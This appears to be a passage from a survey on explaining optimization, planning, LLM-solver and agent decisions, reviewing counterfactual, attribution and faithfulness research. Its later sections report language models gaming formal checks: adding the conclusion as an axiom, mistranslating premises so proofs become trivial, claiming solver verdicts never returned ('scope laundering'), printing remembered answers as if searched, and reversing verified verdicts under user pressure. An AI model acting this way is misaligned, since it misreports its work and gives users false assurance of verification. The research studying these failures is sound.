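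The autoencoder's copy of a map is imperfect, and a small error could change the best path before the search begins. Vivier-Ardisson and colleagues therefore also train the autoencoder to preserve the costs that the network predicts.

CF-OPT also avoids the zero slopes that make it hard to pass explanations back through a solver, by following the cost gap between the alternative path and the current best path instead of the decision itself. This gap changes smoothly with the map even while the best path stays the same, and it reaches zero when no other path has a lower cost than the alternative. The search solves the path problem again at each step to find the current best path. It can get stuck at a solution that is only locally the nearest, so it lacks the guarantee that integer programming offers.

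CF-OPT can also find when the chosen decision would have been at least a given percentage worse than the best one, without the user having to name an alternative. In the delivery example, the motorway stops being the best road when rain drops below 0.667, and it is 10 per cent slower than the best road at about 0.41. A dispatcher could use these two figures to judge how robust the recommendation is.

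To test whether the counterfactual maps were realistic, the team passed them through an autoencoder and checked whether their best paths remained good. The autoencoder tends to erase fine noise, so a path that was best only because of that noise loses its advantage. Across 40 searches of each kind, this check separated CF-OPT's maps from the naive ones better than comparing the images did. Keeping the 64 numbers near the typical length improved realism by both measures. Training the autoencoder to preserve costs produced better explanations across 50 tasks.

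These results are encouraging but somewhat circular, because the study used autoencoders both to produce realistic maps and to measure how realistic they were. It did not test whether the maps made sense to people. CF-OPT also requires continuous inputs, so it could not have found the Los Angeles explanation, which replaced the category "midday" with another.

### How much an input improved the decision

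A counterfactual concerns one alternative. A manager may have a broader question, such as whether the weather data improve the company's decisions at all. Ziliaskopoulos, Vinel and Smith (2026), in *Decision-Value Attribution in Predict-then-Optimize Systems*, answer it with Shapley values, but they attribute the value of the final decision instead of the forecast. In the Shapley formula, they set

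$$v(S)=U(z_S;\tilde y)-U(z_\varnothing;\tilde y),$$

where *z*_S is the solver's decision when the predictor knows only the inputs in *S*, and *U* is how good that decision is if the outcome is *ỹ*. An input gets no credit for changing a forecast unless the change leads to a decision with a different value.

The outcome *ỹ* can be either the model's full prediction or what really happened. Suppose average rain is 0.5, so the delivery company would choose the river road without a forecast. The forecast of 0.8 makes it choose the motorway. According to the model's predictions, the forecast saves 2.4 minutes. If the rain turns out to be 0.3, the motorway takes 28.6 minutes and the river road would have taken 24.5, so the forecast has made the trip 4.1 minutes longer.

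Ziliaskopoulos and colleagues made this comparison for batteries that trade electricity in California. In 44.3 per cent of the cases they explained, wind speed data improved the decision according to the model's predictions but worsened it at the real prices. The next highest rate for any input was 29.7 per cent. An explanation of the forecast alone could not have shown this, because it does not use the real prices.

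Their other case places ambulances in Manhattan, using hourly forecasts of demand in 45 zones. With three waiting points that each covered a radius of two kilometres, only 0.3 per cent of the combinations of inputs they tried changed how much demand the ambulances covered. The same three points were best for nearly any forecast, even though they left almost 30 per cent of demand uncovered. A standard attribution would still rank the inputs by their influence on the forecast, so a dispatcher might wrongly believe those inputs had determined where the ambulances waited. This is a real example of the problem with the pump, whose urgent flag made no difference to the repair plan. With five waiting points, or a radius of one kilometre, the forecasts did matter.

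The team also tested the rankings by adding inputs in order of importance and recording how quickly the decisions improved. The new method scored 0.63 for the batteries and 0.80 for the ambulances, compared with 0.48 and 0.66 for SHAP applied to the forecast. The battery result is less certain because the test used only 30 cases and the margins of error overlap. Removing one input at a time scored almost as well on the batteries, at 0.60. The new method also has to solve the decision problem again for every combination of inputs, so the team grouped the inputs to keep the number of combinations manageable.

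### Counterfactuals for the solver's own numbers

Sometimes the person asking for an explanation is not interested in the predictor. Residents of a district without a health centre may want to know how much larger its population would have to be for the solver to open one there. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Integer Optimization Problems*, Engelhardt, Kurtz and colleagues (2025) study questions like this for problems with whole-number decisions, such as whether to open a centre.

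A counterfactual is weak if at least one of the best solutions after the change has the property the person wants, and strong if all of them do. In the delivery example, the river road and the town road tie when rain is exactly 4/7. This is only a weak counterfactual for the river road, because the solver could still pick the town road. Anyone who relies on the explanation as a guarantee needs a strong counterfactual.

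Finding either kind is very hard. For each proposed change, the method has to show that no other solution would be better, which is already a hard problem. Engelhardt and colleagues prove that the task belongs to a class that computer scientists believe is harder than NP-complete problems, even if only one constraint may change. Their exact method took up to a few hours on problems with at most 40 items.

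In *Decision-Tree Surrogates for Weak Counterfactual Explanations in Integer Optimization*, Goerigk, Kurtz and Merten (2026) give up the guarantee of the smallest change for speed. They approximate the set of valid counterfactuals with a specially built decision tree, which also lets them change several constraints at once. In tests on item-packing and facility-location problems, they found good counterfactuals much faster than the available alternatives.

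*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a much faster way to explain a classifier, which finds optimal counterfactuals in milliseconds after a one-off preparation phase. An operator can expect an explanation within seconds or minutes for a forest followed by a solver, but may have to accept an approximate one for a large problem with whole-number decisions.

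A counterfactual for the solver alone can also repeat the mistake about the river road. It might change one travel time and leave the others as they are, although no weather would have that effect. If a predictor supplies the solver's numbers, the search for a counterfactual has to include the predictor.

### Asking a planner for the alternative plan

People ask the same kind of question about plans. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, showed 15 people animations of three plans and collected 168 questions. They classed about 90 per cent as contrastive questions about decisions in the plan, partly because they read "Why did it do A?" as "Why did it do A instead of not doing A?" The most common type, with 75 questions, was about why an action was in the plan. Another 35 questions were about why the plan used one action instead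 of another.

Their system answers by making the planner produce the plan that the user had in mind:

1. The user picks a type of question and fills in the details.
2. The system translates the question into an extra constraint.
3. The same planner solves the problem again with the constraint.
4. The system checks that the new plan is valid under the original rules and shows the two plans side by side.

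In one example, two robots, Tom and Jerry, have to move two pallets around a warehouse. In the original plan, which takes 20.0 minutes, Tom prepares the shelves and Jerry delivers both pallets. Tom passes pallet 2 at shelf 6, so a user might ask, "Why does Tom not load pallet 2 at shelf 6?"

To translate this, the system creates a new fact, "has done load pallet", which becomes true only when a robot finishes loading a pallet. It then adds a goal that this fact must be true for Tom, pallet 2 and shelf 6, so the planner must find a plan in which Tom loads that pallet. The new plan takes 23.5 minutes, so the system answers that the user's suggestion would take 3.5 minutes longer. If the user instead asks why an action is in the plan, the system forbids that action. If the question is about timing, it allows the action only within a certain period.

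The planner can satisfy such a constraint by including the required action without making it useful. When the question was why Tom did not prepare shelf 4, the planner added a pointless visit to shelf 4 and then continued as before, for a total of 23.0 minutes. Krarup and colleagues created a stricter translation that requires the action to help achieve a goal. The resulting plan took 29.0 minutes, so the same suggestion added 6 more minutes when preparing shelf 4 had to serve a purpose.

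Planning again usually takes little extra time. Krarup and colleagues generated 840 constrained problems from three standard planning tests. For each of the 12 original problems, the median extra planning time was below four seconds, although individual cases ranged from 245 seconds faster to 117 seconds slower. The planner found no plan for 86 of the 840 within the time limit, which was three minutes for all but one of the original problems. They also asked up to 12 questions in a row about each of 30 problems, keeping all the earlier constraints. After the twelfth question, the planner could still solve two thirds of these problems within five minutes.

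Some of the constrained plans were better than the originals. Adding a constraint can't improve the best possible plan, so the planner had missed a better one the first time. Such results are useful to someone who suspects a flaw in the plan. But the comparison can also be wrong about how much a suggestion would worsen the plan, because the planner may find a poor version of the user's plan even when a good one exists.

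### What users thought of the comparisons

Krarup and colleagues tested the system with 20 volunteers, who imagined working in the warehouse and explored its plan until they felt they understood it. Ten saw the original and new plans with the differences shown in colour and the costs highlighted. The other ten saw the same plans without these aids. Both groups then rated their satisfaction with the explanations on a five-point scale.

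| | With highlighting | Without highlighting |
|---|---|---|
| Median rating | 4 | 3 |
| Average number of questions asked | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| Average time spent | 24.2 minutes | 21.1 minutes |

The researchers report a highly significant difference in satisfaction. Given their test statistic, however, the *p*-value is too small for a comparison of 20 people. This suggests they counted every rating as an independent observation, so the evidence is weaker than it appears.

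Both groups could ask contrastive questions, so the study shows that people liked the highlighting. It does not test whether contrastive answers are better than other kinds, or whether the users understood the plan correctly. Testing volunteers in an imaginary job is also weaker than testing professionals, such as the ship navigators in other researchers' tests of contrastive displays.

The users found the comparisons helpful for seeing how a change affected the plan, but several wanted to know why it had that effect. One asked for the logic behind each action, another for the rules of the plan, and a third for an answer written as a sentence.

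In the warehouse example, they were missing the reason the new plan takes longer. Only one robot can be at a shelf at a time, so when Tom goes back to shelf 6 for pallet 2, Jerry has to wait nearby with pallet 1 until Tom has left and reached the next shelf. The reader can work this out from the two lists of actions and the rules of the warehouse, but the coloured display does not highlight it. Krarup and colleagues suggest that future work use the causal structure of both plans to explain such differences.

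### A wrong travel time that nobody sees

The contrastive answer assumes the planner's model is correct. The system uses the same travel times to make both plans and checks the new one against the original rules, so an error in those times affects everything the user sees.

In the warehouse, the planner assumes the trip between shelf 6 and shelf 1 takes four minutes. Suppose this figure comes from a learned predictor and the trip really takes *t* minutes. If the robots perform the same actions in the same order, the original plan takes about 16 + *t* minutes, because it depends on one such trip. The user's plan takes about 11.5 + 3*t* minutes, because Tom makes the trip three times before Jerry can move.

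| Time between shelves 6 and 1 | Original plan | User's plan |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes, as predicted | 20.0 | 23.5 |
| 2.25 minutes | 18.25 | 18.25 |
| 2 minutes | 18.0 | 17.5 |

If the trip really takes two minutes, the user's plan is half a minute faster. The system would still report that plan as 3.5 minutes slower. This answer is faithful to the planner, but it could persuade the user, who was right, to accept the worse plan.

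The user and the planner may disagree in this way because they have different models of the warehouse. Krarup and colleagues describe model reconciliation, an approach by Chakraborti and colleagues (2017) that treats explanation as a way to remove such differences. The system compares its model with the user's and suggests as few changes as it can to the user's model to make the system's plan optimal there too. If the user believes the trip takes two minutes, the explanation would be, "The trip between shelves 6 and 1 takes four minutes."

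This explanation is much more useful than a list of coloured actions because it identifies the assumption behind the disagreement. A user who has timed the trip could object at once. However, the method corrects only the user's model, so if the planner is wrong, a user who trusts the explanation will learn the predictor's error.

Chakraborti and colleagues also assume that the system has an accurate model of what the user believes. Sreedharan (2018) relaxed this assumption by generating explanations that work for a set of possible user models. Both approaches require optimal plans and cover only classical planning, which leaves out the durations and quantities in the warehouse example. Krarup and colleagues do not assume that the system or the user has access to the other's model. Users of their method can keep adding constraints and may end up rejecting every plan the system offers.

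A relative explanation could connect the planner's answer to the predictor. An engineer could hold the two warehouse plans fixed, find the travel time at which they would take equally long, and search for the smallest change to the predictor's inputs that brings its estimate below that time. The user might read, "Jerry carries both pallets because we expect the trip between shelves 6 and 1 to take four minutes. Tom's plan would be faster if the trip took less than 2.25 minutes, which we would predict if the aisle were empty." Someone standing in the empty aisle could see that the prediction was wrong. Forel and colleagues tested their method only on solvers, and Krarup and colleagues took the travel times as fixed, so this combination still needs to be tested.

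## Language models that write a problem for a solver and report its answer

The warehouse users chose a type of question from a list, so the system knew which constraint to add. With a language model at the front of the pipeline, people can ask in their own words. The model translates the question into a formula or program, a solver works out the answer, and a language model, often the same one, reports it in ordinary sentences. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, call these steps formalization, decision and narration, and write them as a chain:

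$$q\;\xrightarrow{\;F\;}\;\varphi\;\xrightarrow{\;D\;}\;(v,c)\;\xrightarrow{\;\chi\;}\;v\;\xrightarrow{\;N\;}\;a.$$

Here *q* is the question, *F* is the formalization and φ is the resulting formula. The solver *D* returns a verdict *v*, which is "satisfiable" if some combination of true and false values makes the formula true and "unsatisfiable" if none does. It also returns a certificate *c* as evidence for the verdict. A separate checker χ can verify the certificate without relying on the solver. The narration *N* then produces the answer *a* that the person reads.

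Each step has its own condition for being faithful. Let φ\* be the formula that the person intended, ρ the rule that converts a verdict into an answer to the question, and ê(*a*) the conclusion stated in the final text. The three conditions are

$$\text{formalization: }D(\varphi)=D(\varphi^*),\qquad \text{verdict: }v=D(\varphi),\qquad \text{narration: }\hat e(a)=\rho(v).$$

The formula the language model writes has to lead to the same verdict as the intended formula. The model then has to report the verdict the solver returns for that formula, and give the conclusion that follows from it in the final text.

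### What a certificate covers

Suppose the nursing service has a rule that every patient on insulin gets a morning visit. Mr Brown does not get one, and a new dispatcher asks whether it follows that he is not on insulin. Write *I* for "Mr Brown is on insulin" and *M* for "Mr Brown gets a morning visit". To test the conclusion, the language model adds its opposite, *I*, to the known facts:

$$(\neg I\vee M)\wedge\neg M\wedge I.$$

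The bracket expresses the rule that either he is not on insulin or he gets a morning visit. Together with *I*, it implies *M*, which contradicts ¬*M*. The formula is therefore unsatisfiable, so the conclusion follows. This derivation is the certificate, and the rule, *I* and ¬*M* form a conflict set.

The table shows this case and three ways in which the language model could go wrong.

| What the language model does | Formula | Verdict | Answer the dispatcher reads |
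|---|---|---|---|
| Translates and reports correctly | (¬*I* ∨ *M*) ∧ ¬*M* ∧ *I* | Unsatisfiable | It follows |
| Reverses the rule | (¬*M* ∨ *I*) ∧ ¬*M* ∧ *I* | Satisfiable | It does not follow |
| Adds the conclusion as a fact | (¬*I* ∨ *M*) ∧ ¬*M* ∧ ¬*I* ∧ *I* | Unsatisfiable | It follows |
| Reports the verdict wrongly | (¬*I* ∨ *M*) ∧ ¬*M* ∧ *I* | Unsatisfiable | It does not follow |

A certificate shows only that the verdict is right for the formula. The solver can therefore supply a valid one in every row, even if the formula doesn't express the dispatcher's question or the final sentence doesn't match the verdict.

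When the model adds the conclusion as a fact, the dispatcher gets the right answer for the wrong reason. This case meets Huang and Deng's condition for formalization, which compares verdicts, not formulas. The condition is enough for someone who wants only the answer, but it doesn't guarantee a correct explanation. If the formula contained *M* instead of ¬*M*, it would still "prove" that Mr Brown is not on insulin, even though a morning visit wouldn't settle whether he is.

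### The hope of 2023

Two papers from 2023 presented solvers as a remedy for unfaithful reasoning. Language models often write a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer, but the answer need not follow from the steps. *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) shows a model answering a maths problem with 0, a number that appears nowhere in its reasoning. In the paper's method, the model writes a mixture of comments and program code, and an interpreter or solver runs the code, so the code does produce the answer.

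This method was more accurate than a standard chain of thought on 9 of 10 datasets. When the language model itself had to work out the result of the code, accuracy on school maths problems fell by 50.8 percentage points.

Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the translation step "is still opaque". Their guarantee also does not cover the comments, which most readers would find easier to understand than the code. The interpreter ignores the comments, and nothing in the main experiments forced them to match the code.

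The facts the model supplies can also be wrong. When asked whether Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's success, the model correctly answered yes, but its reasoning included the claim that Pakistan contains Afghanistan and India. Human raters checked the reasoning behind correct answers and accepted only 66.7 per cent of it on this set of general-knowledge questions, compared with over 90 per cent for maths problems.

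In *Logic-LM*, Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023) divided the work in the same way, using theorem provers and constraint solvers. They describe the reasoning as faithful if the translation is correct. However, on logic questions from the US law school admission test, only 32.6 per cent of the formulas GPT-4 wrote ran. When a formula failed, the system used an ordinary chain of thought instead.

*Draft-and-Prune* (Ni, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system answered 43.04 per cent of the questions correctly with this fallback and 19.56 per cent without it. More than half of the correct answers therefore came from the kind of reasoning the solver was meant to replace. A system with such a fallback should show the reader whether the solver produced the answer.

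### Valid formulas with the wrong meaning

Pan and colleagues also returned the solver's error messages to the model so that it could repair its formulas. The share of formulas that ran rose from 32.6 to 39.8 per cent, but the accuracy of those that ran fell from 60.0 to 58.8 per cent. Error messages can identify bad grammar, but not errors of meaning, such as when GPT-4 confused "above" with "below".

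*A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues, 2025) reports the same limit with newer models. Most errors of meaning in its sample were wrongly stated constraints, such as a meeting time of 9:16 instead of 9:18, and the solver cannot check which is correct.

Ni and colleagues reduce such errors by having the model draft several plans in ordinary language and write a program from each. They discard any program that allows no answer or more than one, then take a majority vote among the rest. GPT-4 answered 78.43 per cent of the law school questions correctly this way, without any fallback. The filter works because each multiple-choice question has exactly one right answer. It cannot remove a mistranslation that also leads to a single answer, and it does not suit the many practical questions that have several right answers,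 such as which of several schedules would work.

A model might also mistranslate a problem in a way that makes it easier to prove. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) tested this in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, using GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 logic problems. The models had to decide whether a conclusion was true, false or uncertain given some premises. They wrote the premises as axioms (statements taken as given) in Lean, a language whose checker verifies proofs, and then tried to prove the conclusion or its negation.

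When a model wrote the axioms and the proof together, 87 to 99 per cent of its outputs passed Lean's checks. Kim and colleagues also told the models which answer to prove, running each problem once for "true" and once for "false". Faithful axioms should not allow both proofs unless the premises are contradictory. Even in a version where the prompt hinted that a literal translation might not be enough, the models mostly reported failure if they could not prove the assigned answer, and the team found no evidence of systematic gaming.

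This is reassuring, but their detection method was imperfect. They had another language model judge the translations behind 124 wrong answers, and it classed 95 as faithful. A valid proof from a faithful translation cannot give a wrong answer to a sound problem, so those 95 cases must involve either faulty or ambiguous problems or mistranslations that the judge missed. The team found examples of both.

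### When one stage translates and another proves

Separating the two tasks revealed different errors. In the first stage, the model wrote the axioms and the statement to be proved. In the second, it was given these and told to add only the proof.

GPT-5 nevertheless added axioms in 107 of 909 runs. Kim and colleagues excluded two of these because the problems were faulty, and classified the other 105. In 59 of them, the new axiom was the conclusion that the model had to prove. These additions tended to follow failed proof attempts. DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the axioms in the second stage. Its errors occurred in the first stage, where it mistranslated the premises.

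In one example, a premise states that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. The proof needs another rule linking Tokyo to those Olympics. GPT-5 translated the premise faithfully, could not complete the proof and added the conclusion as an axiom. It then answered "uncertain", acknowledging that the axiom was not legitimate. DeepSeek-R1 instead translated the premise as if it already referred to the last Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion. It wrote in its reasoning that this reading would make the proof trivial. It answered "true", which was correct, and the judge missed the mistranslation.

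A simple program can catch GPT-5's kind of error by comparing the axioms before and after the proof and rejecting any additions. DeepSeek-R1's kind is harder to catch because the axioms are the same in both stages, so someone has to compare them with the original text.

Separation also reduced accuracy, from between 70 and 87 per cent when the models chose their answer and did everything in one pass to between 59 and 76 per cent with two stages. The second stage could not send a bad translation back for correction, which may have encouraged GPT-5 to add axioms. A system that allowed such corrections might keep the useful record of each stage without losing as much accuracy.

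### Reporting a verdict without running the solver

A language model can also write a formula and then report a verdict that the solver never returned. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) studied this in contract law using ContractNLI, a dataset that pairs clauses from real confidentiality agreements with statements that may or may not follow from them.

The original labels reflect how people interpret contracts, so the team relabelled 400 examples by strict logic. With *P* for the clause and *H* for the statement, the definitions are:

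- **Entailment:** *P* ∧ ¬*H* is unsatisfiable, so the statement must be true.
- **Contradiction:** *P* ∧ *H* is unsatisfiable, so the statement must be false.
- **Neutral:** Neither holds.

The new definitions changed 109 labels, 89 of them to neutral. For example, one clause allows the recipient to use information only for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. Strictly, this doesn't limit the recipient to purposes stated in the agreement unless the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure, though most readers might infer that limit anyway. Even with written guidelines, two annotators agreed on only 81 per cent of the labels.

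The team then added modified statements, for a total of 610 examples, and compared several methods. In one, the language model only read the text. In another, it translated the text into formulas, and the prompt told it to classify the example by running the solver. In a third, the team actually ran the solver, Z3. The table gives each method's accuracy and the share of solver programs that were still invalid after three rounds of repair.

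| Model | Model reads the text | Model reports a result from the formulas | Z3 runs | Invalid programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% | 23.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% | 15.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% | 28.7% |

Every model's reported results were more accurate than Z3's, but the models often classified clauses as entailment or contradiction, as if by formal reasoning, when Z3 returned neutral for the same formulas. Wang and colleagues call this "scope laundering". Its rate ranged from 15.3 per cent for GPT-OSS to 52.5 per cent for Qwen. Excluding invalid inputs lowers Qwen's rate to 28.6 per cent. The prompt may have encouraged scope laundering by asking for a solver's result.

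In Huang and Deng's terms, the verdict is unfaithful because *v* differs from *D*(φ), though the formula may be faithful. The reported answer can still be correct, for example when the model rightly labels a clause as supporting a statement but leaves an assumption out of its formula. A lawyer could reasonably value that answer, but should know that it came from the model and not from a proof.

This failure is the easiest of the four to prevent. The software should run the solver itself, verify the certificate and not accept any verdict from the language model. Huang and Deng tested this arrangement with four small models. Under pressure from the user, Llama contradicted a verified verdict 62 per cent of the time, but every answer the system delivered was correct because it came from the checker.

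### Solving the problem before writing the program

Running the solver helps little if the program already contains the answer. In *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026) examined 2,000 outputs from three models that write a long reasoning trace before the program. The tasks were scheduling meetings, planning visits to friends, solving logic puzzles and stacking blocks. The researchers prompted the models to leave the solving to the program.

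In 85 per cent of the traces, the models tried or ruled out values for the unknowns, which is the solver's job. This work made up 24 per cent of the reasoning text. Amonkar and colleagues used language models to label the traces and programs, and these labels matched reference labels in 90 to 98 per cent of cases.

Most of this effort was wasted, because the program usually computed the answer again. However, 163 of the 1,791 programs that ran took at least part of their answer from the trace. In one of the paper's examples, Ann, Bob and Cy need seats in chairs 1 to 3, Ann has to sit to the left of Bob, and Cy cannot have chair 1. If the trace's answer is the order Ann, Bob, Cy, the program could use it by printing that order, by putting Cy in chair 3 and searching only for the other two seats, or by searching all the seats in an order chosen to find that answer first. An independent program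 would use only the original constraints.

The next table shows how often each kind of program was correct when the trace's answer was wrong.

| What the program does with the trace's answer | Number of programs | Correct when that answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prints it | 47 | 0 of 19 |
| Fixes part of it | 88 | 1 of 13 |
| Arranges the search to find it | 28 | 2 of 2 |
| Searches independently | 1,628 | 27 of 84 |

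Independent programs corrected the trace's mistake about a third of the time, but 37 of the 84 printed the same wrong answer as the trace. The model may have misread the problem in both the trace and the program, or the judge may have missed a subtler form of inheritance.

When the trace's answer was right, all four kinds of program were correct at least 93 per cent of the time. Testing only the output therefore cannot distinguish a program that searched from one that printed a remembered answer. The explanation "the solver chose this schedule because it meets every constraint" is false if the program contains no constraints. Such a program also cannot be used to answer a contrastive question, which requires adding a constraint and searching again.

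Copying occurred mostly in a few settings. GPT-OSS wrote 40 of the 47 programs that printed an answer, and all 40 were for planning visits and written in Python, a general-purpose language. The models also did more solving in their traces when they wrote Python, which required them to design the search, than when they wrote only the constraints for a dedicated solver.

### Hiding the values from the model

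Warnings in the prompt reduced the share of the trace spent on solving by only about a quarter. Replacing the values in the problem with placeholders worked better. The model received placeholders such as "Person1" for a person and "T1" for a time, and the program received the real values only when it ran. The model could still describe the problem's structure but had little to solve.

This cut the solving text by 97 per cent, from an average of 2,820 tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process) to 78. Accuracy rose by 2.6 percentage points, although the margin of error includes no change. GPT-OSS improved from 66 to 82 per cent on planning visits in Python, partly because it could no longer copy wrong answers from its traces.

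Supplying the values separately from the program can also make explanations easier to test. An engineer can change one person's availability and rerun the same program to see whether the schedule changes. This directly tests what the program does, without relying on the model's account of its own reasoning, which is also weak evidence about agents.

Amonkar and colleagues tested placeholders with two models and only on the two scheduling tasks, where the values are easy to separate from the rest of the problem. Placeholders are harder to use in a contract because its meaning depends on the wording. Qwen's reasoning also became 54 per cent longer with placeholders, partly because it allowed for values it had not been given. A model can still mistranslate a problem that uses placeholders, for example by writing "before T1" where the original has "after T1".

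### From the verdict to the final sentence

The final answer can be wrong even when the formula is correct and the verdict is verified, because the language model may misstate the verdict when reporting it. This was rare in ordinary conditions. When Huang and Deng gave five small models correct verdicts to report, four made no mistakes and the fifth, Llama, reversed 4 of 240. However, text from an untrusted source can make a model report the opposite of a correct verdict.

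Checking that the final text repeats the solver's verdict correctly is not a sufficient safeguard. In the insulin example, the correct verdict is "unsatisfiable", which means the conclusion follows. The table shows three possible reports and the results of three checks.

| Report | Repeats the solver's verdict? | Conclusion fits the verdict it repeats? | Conclusion fits the solver's verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
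| "Unsatisfiable, so it follows" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Unsatisfiable, so it does not follow" | Yes | No | No |
| "Satisfiable, so it does not follow" | No | Yes | No |

The second report passes the first check because it repeats the verdict correctly and only then draws the wrong conclusion. The third passes the second check because it is consistent, although it starts from the wrong verdict. Only the last check catches both errors, because it compares the final conclusion, ê(*a*), with the conclusion that follows from the solver's verdict, ρ(*v*).

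The software has to compute ρ(*v*) to make this comparison, so it can give that conclusion to the user without using a language model to state it. For the dispatcher, a fixed rule could turn "unsatisfiable" into "Yes, it follows that Mr Brown is not on insulin." Huang and Deng prove that this removes every reversal if the formalization is faithful and the checker has verified the verdict.

The rule ρ has to suit the question. "Unsatisfiable" means yes here only because the formula includes the opposite of the conclusion. If the dispatcher asks whether two visits can both fit into the morning, and the formula states the visits and their times, "unsatisfiable" means no. Choosing ρ is therefore part of the formalization, and a wrong choice would produce the wrong answer every time.

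Fixed rules are also easier to write for reporting a yes-or-no answer than for explaining it. Pan and colleagues used them for simple verdicts but developed a version that uses a language model for more complicated results, for example to turn a list of positions into a sentence about which vehicle is the oldest. If a model writes a paragraph about why the conclusion follows, later sentences can be wrong even if the first is correct. For a short proof, the software could print each premise the solver used beside the sentence it came from. The dispatcher would then see the insulin rule and could notice if the model had reversed it.

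### Fewer unsupported claims, but more missed ones

The contract study provides some evidence that a solver can make a system less likely to claim more than the text supports. Claude classed neutral examples as entailment in 20.3 per cent of all cases when it read the text directly, but in only 3.9 per cent when it translated the text into formulas that Z3 ran. All of Claude's programs eventually ran, so this improvement did not come from programs that failed to give an answer.

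With the solver, however, the system missed more statements that did follow. Claude classed entailed statements as neutral in 2.5 per cent of cases when reading and 5.4 per cent with the solver. For GPT-OSS, the figure rose from 6.5 to 18.1 per cent. The comparison also favours the solver, because Wang and colleagues relabelled the examples by the solver's own standard, and a lawyer might consider some of the "unsupported" claims sound.

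A solver does not always improve accuracy. In the earlier study by Amonkar and colleagues, models did better in 15 of 24 combinations of model and task when they solved the problem directly than when they wrote a program. When a solver does not improve accuracy, the case for using it depends on whether someone can inspect the formula. A user who sees only the words "formally verified" cannot do so, and may trust a mistranslation more than an ordinary mistake.

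The solver's neutral verdicts could also be useful. Wang and colleagues propose that, after such a verdict, the system find the smallest set of assumptions that would settle the question and show it to a lawyer. For the confidentiality clause, the system might report, "This follows if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure." The lawyer could then look for that purpose in the agreement without checking the whole proof. Wang and colleagues have not yet tested the proposal with lawyers.

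## Finding the step that caused a failure in language-model agents

A language-model agent chooses its next stage as it runs, whereas an engineer fixed the order of stages in every system discussed so far. The model reads the task and the record of earlier actions and results, then picks an action, such as searching a database or sending an email. It repeats this until it marks the task as finished. The programs it can call are its tools, and each action with its result is a step.

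An agent that handles complaints for an online shop might read the refund policy, look up twenty orders, issue three refunds and email the customer. On a second attempt at the same task, it might look up the orders in a different sequence or skip the policy. An engineer therefore can't list the steps in advance, and the step that caused a failure may not occur in the next run.

### The argument that component explanations cannot be combined

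After a failed run, an engineer might have a map of the important pixels in a screenshot, weights for the words in the prompt, and a log of tool calls. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* argues that nobody can combine these records to find the source of the failure, because they offer no way to compare looking at the wrong part of a screenshot with choosing the wrong tool.

Mistakes can also surface late. A misread screen might narrow the agent's reasoning two steps later, affect its choice of tool after four steps, and cause a visible failure only after seven. Separate explanations of each step would not explain the run as a whole. In a service that handles many users' overlapping requests, an engineer investigating a failure may have thousands of these explanations and must first work out which request each one belongs to.

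The paper also rejects Shapley values for dividing credit among an agent's components. Computing them requires measuring the system's performance with every combination of components, but an agent can't run without its perception module, so most combinations have no meaningful value.

*Interpreting Agentic Systems* supports these objections with reasoning, not experiments. Other researchers have since tested several ways of explaining failed runs, and their results are relevant to most of the objections.

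### Grading the records of failed runs

Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, compared attributions with explanations based on an agent's trace, the full record of its steps. They began with a task that suits attributions, sorting job adverts into IT and other jobs. They changed the adverts slightly and checked whether the ranking of words by importance stayed the same. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, was 0.86 for a simple word-based model and 0.61 for a small neural network. This measures stability rather than faithfulness, since a method that always ranked words alphabetically would score 1.

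The agent experiments used TAU-bench Airline, a set of customer-service tasks such as rebooking a flight, and AssistantBench, a set of open-ended web research tasks. Another language model, GPT-5, read each trace without being told the outcome and marked whether the run had any of six kinds of problem. The table gives the results for the airline tasks.

| Problem | Share of failed runs | Share of successful runs |
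|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent tracking of the task's state | 52.6% | 19.4% |
| Actions that don't fit the user's goal | 63.2% | 41.9% |
| Departure from the plan | 21.1% | 12.9% |
| Poor recovery from errors | 68.4% | 67.7% |
| Wrong choice of tool | 26.3% | 29.0% |
| Incorrect use of a tool | 31.6% | 45.2% |

Inconsistent state tracking, such as working from an outdated booking, was 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones. Agents succeeded in 37.5 per cent of the runs with this problem and 73.5 per cent of those without it.

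This result comes from a small sample. The percentages correspond to 10 of 19 failed runs and 6 of 31 successful ones, although the paper elsewhere reports 22 failures and 28 successes on the same tasks. The pattern did not recur on AssistantBench, where GPT-5 found the problem in 45.2 per cent of failed runs and in one of the two successful ones, but two successes are too few for a firm conclusion.

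The association also doesn't show that poor state tracking caused the failures. Harder tasks could produce both, and Chaduvula and colleagues describe their conclusions as mainly correlational. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, show how such figures can mislead. In a collection of attacks on agents, 84.9 per cent of the successful attacks reached the agent through the replies of online services, but 84.6 per cent of all the tasks delivered their attack that way, so the first figure doesn't show that agents trust such replies too much. After adjusting for the type of attack and the behaviour it aimed at, they detected no difference between this route and the others.

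Chaduvula and colleagues also tried attributions on the airline runs. They trained a small model to predict each run's success using only GPT-5's six marks, then computed Shapley values for its predictions. The values ranked the kinds of problem sensibly, with fit to the user's goal first and state tracking second, but could not show where a particular run went wrong.

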